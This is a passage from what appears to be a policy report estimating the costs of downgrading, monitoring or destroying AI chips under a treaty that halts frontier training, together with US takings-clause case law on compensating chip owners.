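If the ban removed half of all demand and no new chips arrived, the remaining demand would have to grow by 66% in two years for rents to recover. With 40 new units of supply, it would have to grow by 146%. Growth of that size is possible. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that the number of tokens produced by inference had risen tenfold in a year. But tokens have also become cheaper to produce, so demand for chips grew more slowly. Demand might level off if developers could no longer release better models.

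Rents would probably fall at first, even if they rose later. The ban would remove training demand on the first day, while new inference customers would arrive and old chips would fail only over time. With e = 1 and no change in supply, losing 25–50% of demand would lower the rent to between $1.37 and $2.06 an hour. If rents fell to the break-even level, about $0.63 an hour in the earlier example, owners would start switching chips off, which would limit any further fall.

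### Slower obsolescence

Even a lasting fall in rent could cost owners less than it seems, because old chips would lose value more slowly if better ones stopped arriving. An H100 that rents for $1.50 an hour is worth about $11,400 if rent falls 20% a year, $23,600 if rent falls 5% a year and the chip lasts seven years, and $29,900 if rent stays at $1.50. The last figure is not far below the $35,800 the chip was worth with a higher rent that fell faster.

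This benefit depends on a lasting halt. Buyers would pay less for old chips if they expected the agreement to collapse within two years and better chips to return. Software could also keep improving, which would let each chip produce more tokens and lower the price per token.

### Downgrading every chip at once

Retention ratios from existing markets apply when most other chips keep their full abilities. If a government downgraded every chip, total output would fall and the price per unit of output would rise. Suppose each chip lost a quarter of its output. If the price elasticity of demand (e) were 1, the price would rise by a third and owners would earn as much as before. If e were 2, they would keep about 87% of their income.

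Customers would bear much of the cost of the downgrade through higher prices. Owners would seek compensation for their own losses, but those losses would understate the total cost. Destroying some chips would also raise the value of those left in service.

### Confinement to monitored sites

The draft by Scher and colleagues confines large clusters to monitored facilities. An owner could therefore sell a cluster only to a buyer with an approved site, enough electricity and cooling, and permission to move the chips. Few buyers would qualify, so each could demand a low price, especially from an owner who had to sell quickly to repay a loan.

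The H200s in Hong Kong are an extreme case of this problem. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but regulators kept most of them in a place that could not power them. An agreement could avoid this by approving the data centres where chips already run, as the draft would for large sites. The owner could then keep renting them out, even if nobody would offer a good price for them. Confinement would therefore reduce a chip's resale price more than its value to an owner who kept using it.

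## What does conversion cost compared with destruction?

An owner who keeps a downgraded chip in place avoids a forced sale but still has to pay for the downgrade. The conversion cost includes labour, equipment, transport, breakage, lost rent and any warranty the owner gives up. Standard conversions are not yet on the market, and Rodriguez and Cox list inference-only retrofit kits among the things engineers should build. The prices of repairs, network equipment and chip rental still allow rough estimates.

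### Labour and equipment

The best evidence on the cost of circuit-board work comes from China, where Nvidia cannot legally repair US-banned chips and about a dozen small firms do it instead. One charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, depending on the fault, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Another charges about 10% of the chip's original selling price, which would be $2,500 to $3,500 for an H100 card at the prices given earlier. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* puts the Chinese black-market price of an H100 at $45,000 to $53,000, so the fee would be $4,500 to $5,300 if the firm based it on that price.

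Converting a chip could cost less than repairing one, because technicians would handle thousands of identical, working chips and would not have to diagnose a different fault each time. But higher wages outside China would raise the cost. A reasonable estimate is $500 to $2,800 per chip.

A network cap can be much cheaper. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment. Hedgehog, a networking company, puts the full cost of a lead network architect at $400 an hour, an upper bound on the rate for most of this work. At that rate, two 40-hour weeks would cost $32,000, or $32 per chip at a site with 1,000 chips. But a cap that the owner cannot easily switch off needs separate equipment.

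Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices for copying and recording network traffic cost less than $10,000 each. At $10,000, a device that enforces a cap would add $39 per chip for a group of 256 chips and $1,250 per chip for a group of eight. Smaller groups restrict training more but cost more per chip to isolate. The device might be cheaper, because a capped connection carries far less traffic than the links Cankaya considered.

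### When a lost week costs more than the technician

If a technician spends five hours converting a server with eight H100s, the labour costs $750 at an assumed $150 an hour, or $2,000 at the network architect's rate of $400. If the server is out of service for a week, the owner also loses about $2,950 in rent, at $2.74 per GPU per hour and 80% use. Switching the server off might save up to $670 in running costs, reducing that loss to about $2,270.

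A company that sells answers instead of renting out its chips could lose more during the conversion. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day, or $390 per chip, compared with $53 per chip in rent. That estimate assumes 50 billion tokens a day, but the throughput Cankaya calculates elsewhere gives about 33 billion, or $260 per chip. The company could limit its loss by renting other chips, unless many owners were converting at once and few chips were available.

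Waiting for a technician could cost more than the work itself. Of the two repair firms that spoke to BNN Bloomberg, one can handle up to 500 chips a month and the other up to 200. If a dozen firms each converted 500 a month, converting all the chips at a 100,000-chip site would take about 17 months. Chips that had to stay off until their turn would wait more than eight months on average and lose about $13,000 each in rent. Most of that loss would disappear if the chips could keep doing permitted work under supervision until a technician was ready.

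Delays are also expensive at new sites. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment estimated that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. A government could reduce such losses by having manufacturers convert new chips before delivery.

### When breakage costs more than both

Suppose conversion halves the value of a $35,800 H100 to $17,900, and 5% of chips break beyond repair. The average loss from breakage is $895 per chip, compared with $94 for the technician in the previous example and $368 for a week's rent. The breakage figure uses $17,900 because the downgrade already accounts for the other half of the chip's value.

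Repairs would reduce this loss. If technicians could fix half of the broken chips for $2,100 each, the average loss would fall to $500 per chip, still slightly more than the labour and lost rent combined. Breakage also costs less when chips are worth less. If rents fell to $1.50 an hour and the converted chip were worth $5,700, a 5% breakage rate would cost $285 per chip without repairs, about the same as the labour and a week's rent combined.

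The 5% rate is an assumption. Shilov's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* reports that cracked processors and separated chip layers are relatively rare and can't be repaired, but that many other faults can. But those chips failed in use, so their faults are weak evidence of how often technicians would damage working chips during conversion. A government could measure the rate by converting a few hundred chips before ordering a large conversion.

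Conversion could also void Nvidia's warranty, which normally lasts three years. If each repair costs $2,100, the 9% annual failure rate given earlier means an owner without a warranty would expect to spend about $190 per chip each year. If every failure destroyed a chip worth $17,900, the expected loss would be about $1,600 per chip each year. Chips more than three years old are usually out of warranty already. For newer ones, governments could ask Nvidia to honour the warranty after an approved conversion.

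### Four kinds of conversion

The table applies these costs to an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and is worth $17,900 after conversion. Every figure is an estimate, and the table leaves out the cost of losing the warranty.

| Cost per chip | Network cap | Firmware limit | Board-level change | Memory removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and testing | $30–100 | $60–100 | $500–2,800 | $2,000–5,000 |
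| Equipment | $40–300 | – | Included above | Included above |
| Transport | – | – | $50–200 | $50–200 |
| Time out of service | 1–2 days | 1–2 days | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| Lost rent | $50–110 | $50–110 | $370–1,470 | $740–2,210 |
| Chips broken | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–5% | 20–80% |
| Loss from breakage | $0–20 | $20–90 | $180–900 | $3,580–14,320 |
| First inspection | $10–50 | $10–50 | $10–50 | $10–50 |
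| Total | $130–580 | $140–350 | $1,110–5,420 | $6,380–21,780 |

The equipment cost range for the network cap is based on isolating chips in groups of 32 to 256. Isolating them in groups of eight could raise the total cost to about $1,500 per chip.

The firmware estimate assumes that the manufacturer spends $50 million on development and testing for a million chips, or $50 per chip. If only 10,000 chips needed the new firmware, development and testing would cost $5,000 per chip. A firmware limit is therefore cheap only for a large number of similar chips, and only if the manufacturer cooperates. It may also be too easy for a determined state to reverse, as Scher and Thiergart warned.

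Removing memory is expensive because the high-bandwidth memory shares a package with the processor. A thin layer called an interposer connects the two, and Shilov calls damage to it unrepairable. The assumed breakage rate of 20–80% is very uncertain, but even 20% breakage would cost more than all the labour in a typical board-level change. Disabling part of the memory through firmware would cost about as much as other firmware limits and have the same security problems.

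### Checking that downgraded chips stay downgraded

The cost of monitoring a downgraded chip depends on how much equipment inspectors need, how often they visit and how many chips each site's cost is spread across.

Network taps copy traffic so that inspectors can check what chips are doing. Cankaya estimates that taps at the outer boundary of a 200,000-chip data centre would cost about $885,000, or $4.40 per chip. That is about 0.01% of the site's upfront cost, even with a hundred times the expected traffic. Taps on the optical links inside would cost 0.2–1.5% of the upfront cost, or $90–700 per chip, based on Cankaya's value of $12 million for a 256-chip unit (about $47,000 per chip). Replacing optical parts that don't work with taps costs about 1% of the data centre's price, but specifying suitable parts when buying reduces this to 0.1%.

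These estimates are broadly consistent with Plan A, which estimates that monitoring will add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. They cover the initial hardware but exclude staff and repeated inspections. They are also percentages of the price of a new site. Taps that cost $700 per chip are 1.5% of a $47,000 investment but 6% of the value of an H100 worth $11,400.

Inspectors would also have to prevent hidden connections that bypass the taps or caps. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a paper from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, estimates that enclosures, sensors and related equipment would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. The estimate comes from a three-week research project and covers only materials. Cankaya's proposal, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, requires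 continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data centre and random checks of its equipment.

Random checks become cheap at large sites because the number needed depends mainly on the share of altered chips that inspectors want to detect. MIRI uses this formula:

Chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If owners have undone the downgrade on 1% of chips and each inspection is reliable, inspectors need to check 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. They need to check roughly the same number whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1% of chips are altered, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

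The next table shows the estimated recurring cost at sites of different sizes. The estimates assume four guards or inspectors on duty around the clock at $75 an hour each, and 299 checks every three months at $500 each. Most of the $500 is a day's lost rent for the eight-chip server that inspectors have to open.

| Chips at the site | Staff per chip, yearly | Checks per chip, yearly | Total over five years, discounted at 10% |
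|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,630 | $600 | $12,200 |
| 10,000 | $260 | $60 | $1,200 |
| 100,000 | $26 | $6 | $120 |

At the smallest site, monitoring each chip would cost more than the $11,400 an H100 is worth even before the downgrade. Moving chips from small sites to large ones would probably be cheaper than guarding each small site, even if transport cost a few hundred dollars per chip. A very large site might need more than four people on duty, but the cost per chip would still be low.

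Inspectors might also require periodic memory wipes, which would erase the progress of any training inside a capped group of chips. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering firm Amodo Design, estimates that wiping a GB200 system takes about 24 hours because its disks are slow. Wiping one compute tray without disks would take about 43 minutes. A 24-hour wipe every month would cost an owner about 3.3% of yearly income, or $630 for the H100 in the example. A 43-minute wipe every week would cost 0.4%, or about $80.

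Weekly wipes, the cheaper schedule, also restrict training more. By the earlier estimate, 128 H100s take about 23 days to perform 10^23 operations, so they could exceed that limit between monthly wipes but could perform only about 3 × 10^22 operations in a week. The operator might try to save the unfinished model elsewhere, and a cap of 1 megabyte per second would let about 600 gigabytes through in a week. Inspectors would therefore need to limit total traffic as well as its speed.

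### What destruction costs

Physically destroying a chip costs little compared with the value it eliminates. No agreement has yet required inspectors to witness the large-scale destruction of AI chips, so all the figures in the next table are assumptions.

| Cost per chip | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Removal from the server | $20–75 |
| Guarded storage and transport | $10–50 |
| Secure shredding | $10–50 |
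| Waste handling | $5–25 |
| Witnessing and records | $5–50 |
| Total disposal cost | $50–250 |

Shredding on site would reduce the risk of theft and avoid some restrictions on moving waste between countries. Since 2025 the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, has required consent for shipments of all electronic waste between its members. Inspectors would still have to count chips before shredding and check that owners had not substituted broken or fake ones.

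Selling the metals in a chip would recover little of the chip's value. If its module contains 0.2–0.4 grams of gold at $140 a gram, and its cooling parts contain 1–2 kilograms of copper at $10 a kilogram, the metals are worth about $40–75 before the refiner's fee. The high-bandwidth memory would probably add nothing, because it is hard to remove intact and other devices cannot easily use it.

The ordinary memory in the server could be worth much more. It comes in plug-in modules, which technicians can remove without touching the AI chips. A server with eight H100s typically has about 2,000 gigabytes of this memory. At an assumed second-hand price of $3–10 per gigabyte, the modules would sell for $6,000–20,000, or $750–2,500 for each AI chip. Actual prices vary with the memory market, and selling modules from thousands of servers at once would lower them.

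The earlier H100 values include a share of the server, so a fair comparison has to subtract the value of any surviving server parts from the cost of destruction. Those parts could also include ordinary processors, disks and network cards. But an order to destroy whole servers would leave the owner with only scrap, and the draft agreement restricts even the salvage of chip components. The salvage value could therefore differ by thousands of dollars per chip, depending on whether the order covers only chips or whole servers.

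Chips that owners keep could still be destroyed later. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, told Rodriguez and Cox that data centres built after an agreement should be destroyed if the agreement collapses. For a chip worth $69,000, a 5% chance of destruction would mean an expected loss of about $3,450, far more than most of the monitoring equipment costs.

### Cheap conversions for old and new chips

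A conversion that is cheap for a new chip can cost more than an old chip is worth. The next table applies the same assumptions to three chips, each of which loses half its value in the downgrade. The A100's value is based on Chinese server prices before the June 2026 increase, and its rent is assumed to be $1 an hour. The H100 rents for $1.50 an hour. The B300's value is one-eighth of the American price of a server, and it rents for $10.85 an hour. The percentages show the conversion cost as a share of the chip's value before the downgrade.

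| Conversion | A100 worth $3,400 | H100 worth $11,400 | B300 worth $69,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cap | $100–490 (3–14%) | $110–510 (1–5%) | $290–900 (0.4–1.3%) |
| Firmware limit | $90–200 (3–6%) | $110–240 (1–2%) | $310–740 (0.5–1.1%) |
| Board-level change | $710–3,670 (21–108%) | $820–4,140 (7–36%) | $2,360–10,600 (3–15%) |
| Memory removal | $2,670–7,420 (79–218%) | $3,600–11,000 (32–97%) | $11,900–41,600 (17–60%) |

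Network caps and firmware limits are cheap for all three chips. A board-level change is affordable for most new chips and many H100s, but could easily cost more than an A100's remaining value. Physically removing memory is not worth the cost for an A100, and is a poor choice even for a B300 unless technicians keep breakage near the low end of the estimate.

Adding the costs of monitoring and disposal to these costs shows how much value a chip must keep for conversion to cost less than destruction. Suppose the H100 worth $11,400 is at a site with 100,000 chips, where monitoring costs $120–600 per chip over five years, including equipment. If salvage brings in nothing, the chip must keep about $1,060 of its value, or 9%, for a network cap to cost less than destruction. That figure uses the high estimates for conversion and monitoring and the low one for disposal. On the same assumptions, the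 chip must keep about $4,700, or 41%, for a board-level change to cost less. If the owner could sell ordinary server memory after destruction, each threshold would rise by $750–2,500. For an A100 worth $1,700 after the downgrade, that could make destruction cheaper than even a network cap.

Monitoring a fully capable chip is also an alternative to converting it. Cankaya estimates that the taps inside a data centre cost up to about $700 per chip, which is less than most board-level changes to an H100. If those taps were enough to verify permitted use, the owner could avoid the conversion and keep the chip's full abilities. They may not be enough for newer racks, where chips communicate over copper cables. Cankaya expects taps on copper to be costly and to require cooperation from equipment makers and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

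## What would governments owe the owners?

Besides paying for conversion and monitoring, a government might have to compensate owners for the value their chips lost. The amount would depend on the form of the order as well as the size of the loss. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. An international agreement would not remove this duty, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a possible way to move American chips into monitored facilities. The government would take the chips by eminent domain, its power to take property from an unwilling owner, and pay for them.

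### Seizing property or restricting its use

American courts treat taking property away very differently from limiting what its owner may do with it. They apply one of three rules:

- If the government seizes or permanently occupies property, it must pay, even if the loss is small.
- If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the government generally must pay. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), and how far it covers other property is unsettled.
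- For other restrictions, a court weighs the owner's financial loss, the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action.

The weighing test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court held that the city owed nothing, partly because the owner could keep running the terminal as before and earn a reasonable return.

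Owners usually lose under this test, even when their losses are large. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), an earlier case that courts still cite, the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking. By the owner's account, the ban cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, and the city paid him nothing. The rule on total loss would not have helped him, because the Court has since said that the rule does not cover even a 95% loss.

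Suppose a downgrade halves the value of the $35,800 H100 from the earlier example. The government's bill could then take three values:

| Order | How a court treats it | Government owes |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the chip | Seizure | $35,800, less any salvage the owner keeps |
| Downgrade the chip | Seizure | $17,900 |
| Downgrade the chip | Restriction on use | Probably nothing |

The chip's residual value saves the government $17,900, and a ruling that the downgrade only restricts use saves it another $17,900. If the chip kept 35% of its value, the residual value would save about $12,500 and the ruling about $23,300. The ruling therefore saves more than the residual value whenever a chip loses more than half its value. But a larger loss strengthens the owner's claim under *Penn Central*.

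### Raisins, eagle feathers and gold mines

The US Supreme Court case *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned owners who kept a financial interest in goods the government took. To support raisin prices, a federal programme made growers set aside 47% of their crop in one season and 30% in the next, without payment. The government sold or gave away these raisins, and growers were entitled to any profit left after expenses, but there was none in one of the two seasons.

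Eight of the nine justices agreed that this was a physical taking, because ownership of the raisins had passed to the government's committee. The growers' right to leftover profit could reduce their compensation but did not change that conclusion. The Court accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much, but it wrote that the Constitution is "concerned with means as well as ends" (quoted in The George Washington Law Review's *Horne v. Dept. of Agriculture*).

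*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned traders in Native American artifacts that contained feathers from eagles and other protected birds. Federal rules banned them from selling the artifacts, even those made before the birds had legal protection. The US Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders did not have to surrender the artifacts and could still possess and transport them. The Court held that losing the most profitable use of property is not enough by itself to count as a taking.

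A ban on large training runs resembles the feather rules, because owners would keep their chips and could still use them for inference. An order to hand chips over for destruction resembles the raisin programme. Under *Horne*, a promise to share the scrap proceeds would lower the compensation owed but would not turn the seizure into a regulation.

An order to switch chips off has a precedent from the Second World War, when the US government closed gold mines to free workers for more urgent mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. The closures were a wartime measure, so the case offers weaker support for denying compensation when an order leaves chips idle for years in peacetime.

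### Gun parts that owners had to destroy

The closest American cases on forced destruction concern bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Congress banned most private possession of machine guns in 1986. In 2018 the government classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them.

In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most compensation claims against the federal government, rejected the owners' claim. The 1986 ban was older than the devices, so the court held that their owners had never acquired a right to keep them. The owners did not dispute the government's interpretation of the ban, so the court assumed it was correct. It did not decide whether an order to destroy property is a physical taking.

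The Supreme Court removed the basis for that ruling in 2024, when it held in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns. Other owners then revived their claims. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025), the US Court of Federal Claims held that a legal demand to destroy or hand over property, backed by criminal penalties, was enough for a physical taking, even if officials seized nothing. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas let a similar claim proceed in *Lane v. United States*.

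In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), the US Court of Federal Claims applied the same reasoning to a manufacturer that said it had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks. The manufacturer valued them at $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30–100 million in total. These rulings let the claims proceed but award no money, and a higher court could still reverse them. Even so, they make it risky for a government to assume it could order owners to destroy their chips without paying them.

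Owners of existing AI chips would have a stronger claim than the owners in *McCutchen*, because no law prohibited the chips when they bought them. A government could reduce future claims by legislating before owners buy more. A general power to regulate AI would probably not be enough, because the Federal Circuit in *McCutchen* relied on a very specific ban, defined by how a device works. A law that set a maximum interconnect speed for all chips sold after a certain date would be closer to that ban. Even such a law might not defeat every claim, because in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to hold that people who acquire property after a restriction takes effect can never challenge it.

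Congress has also avoided paying compensation by exempting what people already own. Its 1986 machine gun ban let owners keep guns they already lawfully possessed, partly to avoid paying them large sums, according to the 2026 bump stock ruling. A similar policy for AI would let owners keep using existing chips at full capability under monitoring, and would apply hardware limits only to new chips.

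### Is a forced downgrade a seizure, a regulation or neither?

The argument that downgrading is a seizure builds on the bump stock rulings. If an order to destroy a whole device takes it, an order to disable a chip's NVLink or part of its memory arguably takes that part. Adding government equipment could also be a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law letting a cable company attach small pieces of equipment to a landlord's building was a taking. A data centre owner could argue the same about a sealed traffic limiter owned by the government. The Court added that rules requiring landlords to provide smoke detectors were still ordinary regulation, so the government would have a stronger defence if chip owners bought and owned the limiters.

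The argument that downgrading is regulation rather than a taking is that owners keep their chips and the government does not acquire the abilities the chips lose. The nearest parallel is a dispute over California's ban on possessing gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds, which owners could permanently alter to hold fewer. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law did not take property on its face, because the government acquired nothing and owners could modify or sell their magazines, according to Justia's summary of *Duncan v. Bonta*.

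The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed that conclusion in *Duncan v. Bonta* in March 2025. The owners then asked the Supreme Court, in their *Petition and Appendix Volume I of III* (2025), to decide whether a state may dispossess people of lawfully acquired property without compensation. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on the law as a whole, so under similar reasoning, an owner whose chips were too expensive to convert could still bring an individual claim.

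Federal law has also forced companies to rebuild expensive equipment. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress required owners of single-hull oil barges to add a second hull or retire the barges by set dates. In *Maritrans v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit treated this as regulation and applied the *Penn Central* test. The barges had lost about 13% of their value, and the court awarded their owner, Maritrans, nothing. The case supports treating a downgrade as regulation, but a chip that lost half its value would give its owner a much better claim than Maritrans had.

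A government could also argue that it owes owners nothing when its order prevents serious harm, whatever form the order takes. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that made owners cut down cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards from disease. The state did not pay for the value of the standing trees. A government that considered frontier training a threat to human survival would have a stronger public purpose than protecting orchards.

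However, this argument would be hard to limit. *McCutchen* points out that the Supreme Court has defined the public uses for which a government may take property as broadly as the government's power to protect the public. If protecting the public always excused the government from paying, the Takings Clause would cover very little. The government withdrew this defence from the bump stock litigation after *Cargill*. Owners could also reply that a fully capable chip is safe when inspectors monitor it, so the government need not alter or destroy it.

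Courts would probably treat a traffic cap or firmware limit as regulation, since it leaves the chip intact. Compulsory removal of components is harder to classify. The government would have a stronger case if owners could choose between a downgrade, monitored full use and storage. The choice would have to be real, unlike the one given to bump stock owners, who could destroy or surrender their devices but lost them either way.

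### Fair market value and what the owner keeps

When the government takes property, it normally owes the owner the property's market value at that time, as the Court confirmed in *Horne*. That is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, so a chip's book or tax value would not decide the amount. If too few similar chips had been sold, each side could estimate the value from expected rent.

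When the government takes part of a property, courts usually subtract what the owner keeps:

Compensation = value before the order − value after it

Compensation for a downgraded chip is its full value minus its residual value, V − R. It is less clear whether compensation should also cover the cost of conversion. An owner could argue that it should, because a buyer would deduct that cost from the price of an unconverted chip. If conversion cost $2,000, the H100 would be worth $15,900 after the order instead of $17,900, and compensation would rise to $19,900.

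A board-level change to an old A100 can cost more than the chip is worth. If the government made the owner pay for the change, the owner could argue that the order had removed all economic use of the chip, and that the exemption for partial losses therefore didn't apply.

The 2026 bump stock ruling lets the manufacturer seek the cost of destroying its devices, because the manufacturer's spending saved the government that money. But this part of the claim depends on the order having been unlawful. Owners who paid to comply with a lawful order could not recover their costs this way, so an agreement would need to specify who pays for conversion.

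### Gains on the chips that remain

Destroying some of an owner's chips could raise the value of the rest. A similar issue arose in *Horne*, because the raisin programme aimed to increase the price of the raisins growers could still sell. Justice Breyer argued in a partial dissent that growers should be compensated only for their net loss, and the commentary in The George Washington Law Review calls this argument persuasive. The majority instead accepted the market value the government had used to fine the growers.

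The difference could be very large for chips. In the earlier example with a price elasticity of 1, removing a quarter of all computing left owners' total income unchanged. An owner who lost 25 of 100 chips would receive the market value of all 25 under the majority's approach, but might receive almost nothing under Breyer's.

### Price changes that the government causes

The Supreme Court has limited compensation for price increases that the government itself causes. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), a dam project in California required land for a new railway route, and land prices rose after the project became known. The Court held that owners could not claim the increase if their land had probably been within the project's scope when the government committed to it. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a steam tug during World War II, when its own demand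 had raised the price of tugs. The Court held that the government did not have to pay for that increase.

These cases could prevent owners from profiting from an agreement that made chips scarce. In the earlier example with strong demand and no new chips, the H100's rent rose to $4.95 an hour. If rent then fell 20% a year, the chip would be worth about $81,900. A government that later destroyed the chip could argue that it should not pay for the value added by its own limits on production. Its argument would be weaker if the original plan covered only Hopper chips and the government later added Blackwell chips.

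Owners can use the same principle when a government's plan lowers prices. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court indicated that the government may not benefit when the threat of taking a property lowers its value. Suppose a training ban cut the H100's rent to $1.50 an hour and its value to $11,400, and the government ordered its destruction a year later. The owner would argue that the ban and the destruction were parts of one plan, and claim the value the chip would have had without either. The government would argue that the ban was a separate restriction for which it owed nothing, and offer the current market value. On the earlier figures, the two amounts could differ by up to $24,400 per chip.

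### Losses that compensation usually leaves out

Compensation covers the property but generally not the business that depends on it. The US Court of Federal Claims cites a case in which the government took farmland for a weapons testing ground, which destroyed the owners' corn-canning business. The government had to pay for the land but not the business. In another case, a security company lost its airline contracts when the government took over airport screening, and the court awarded it nothing.

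A neocloud could therefore lose income from cancelled customer contracts, or default on its debt, without a right to compensation for those losses. Nvidia and other chip designers might seek compensation for their patents. The 2026 ruling lets the bump stock manufacturer argue that the government took ten patents by making them effectively useless. A chip designer would have a weaker claim if it could still use its patents in permitted chips.

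A government can also owe compensation for a temporary order. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government whose regulation takes all use of a property must pay for the period of the taking, even if it later withdraws the regulation. If a court treated a reversible downgrade as a taking, it could award the owner the income lost until officials lifted the restriction.

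### China, the European Union and investment treaties

China's Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation when the state expropriates or requisitions property in the public interest. The law on compensation for restrictions is less developed, although a separate statute provides compensation for financial losses when officials withdraw or change a valid licence for the public good. Compensation for Chinese owners would depend heavily on the legislation that implemented an agreement.

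The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes a similar distinction to American law. Governments must pay fair compensation in good time when they deprive someone of property, but they may regulate its use as far as the general interest requires. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), however, the EU's highest court held that governments could order fish farms to destroy stock during a disease outbreak without compensating them. Diseased fish directly endanger other farms, so the case would be a weak precedent for destroying working chips.

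Investment treaties matter mainly to foreign owners, who can often use them to take a government to international arbitration. The treaties generally require governments to pay fair market value for expropriation, including regulation that removes most of an investment's value. A downgrade that left half of a chip's value would therefore be easier to defend than destruction. Many newer treaties don't treat non-discriminatory measures that protect public welfare as expropriation, except in rare circumstances. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so treaty claims would be more useful to investors from countries that have one with the government concerned.

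## How much does downgrading cut the compensation bill?

If courts treated orders to destroy chips and orders to downgrade them as seizures, the government would owe an owner the full value of a destroyed chip but only the lost value of a downgraded one. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of either compensation bill for AI chips, so the figures below are an original calculation based on market prices and the earlier estimates of retention ratios, conversion costs and monitoring. Other reasonable assumptions could change many of the results by a third or more.

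### Inputs

The H100's rent stays at $2.74 an hour, as in the earlier example. Rents for the A100 and B200 are harder to choose. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* recorded median posted rents in November 2026 of $1.94 an hour for the A100, $3.92 for the H100 and $7.99 for the B200. The H100's $2.74 is 70% of its posted median. If the other two chips also rented for 70% of their posted medians, an A100 would be worth about $15,600 and a B200 about $80,300, which is more than buyers pay for the hardware.

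The calculation instead uses rents of $1.00 for the A100 and $4.50 for the B200, because these give values close to market prices. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026), a consultancy's collection of price estimates, puts servers at about $56,000 per B200 and $31,000 to $40,000 per H100. The Chinese server prices from June 2026 work out to as much as $10,250 per A100.

Running costs are based on the H100's $0.50 an hour and scale with each chip's rated power, which Epoch AI lists as 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100 and 1,200 for the B200. As before, customers use each chip 80% of the time, the discount rate is 10%, and no chip runs for more than seven years.

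Rents fall by 20% a year in the slow case and 40% a year in the fast case. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the H100's rent drops from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, or about 38% a year, which is close to the fast case. It then barely moves until March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years. If rents followed that trend alone, they would fall by 24% a year.

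| Per chip | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.00 | $2.74 | $4.50 |
| Running cost per hour | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.85 |
| Value, slow fall in rent | $8,600 | $35,800 | $57,600 |
| Value, fast fall in rent | $5,300 | $21,300 | $34,300 |
| Cost of a traffic cap | $300 | $360 | $420 |
| Cost of removing NVLink | $2,200 | $3,100 | $3,900 |
| Cost of disabling half the memory | $150 | $240 | $300 |

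The conversion costs are near the middle of the ranges given earlier. Removing NVLink requires work on the circuit board, while firmware disables the memory. Monitoring adds $360 per chip over five years, assuming a site with 100,000 chips. Disposal costs $150, and salvage brings in nothing.

The retention ratios matter most, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- A chip behind a traffic cap keeps 80% of its value. No market price exists for such a chip, so this is a guess. It corresponds to an owner who loses about an eighth of the rent.
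- A chip without NVLink keeps 40%, near the middle of the earlier range of a quarter to three-fifths.
- A chip with half its memory keeps 50%. An H100 that earned three-quarters of its rent, in line with its output on a small model, would keep about 61%, but larger models would lose more.

### The bill for one chip

The next table applies the two formulas from the start. Each percentage is the break-even ratio, the share of its value that a chip must keep for the downgrade to cost less than destruction:

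Break-even ratio = (salvage + conversion + monitoring − disposal) / full value

| Chip and fall in rent | Destruction | Traffic cap | No NVLink | Half the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, slow | $8,750 | $2,380 (6%) | $7,720 (28%) | $4,810 (4%) |
| A100, fast | $5,450 | $1,720 (10%) | $5,740 (45%) | $3,160 (7%) |
| H100, slow | $35,950 | $7,880 (2%) | $24,940 (9%) | $18,500 (1%) |
| H100, fast | $21,450 | $4,980 (3%) | $16,240 (16%) | $11,250 (2%) |
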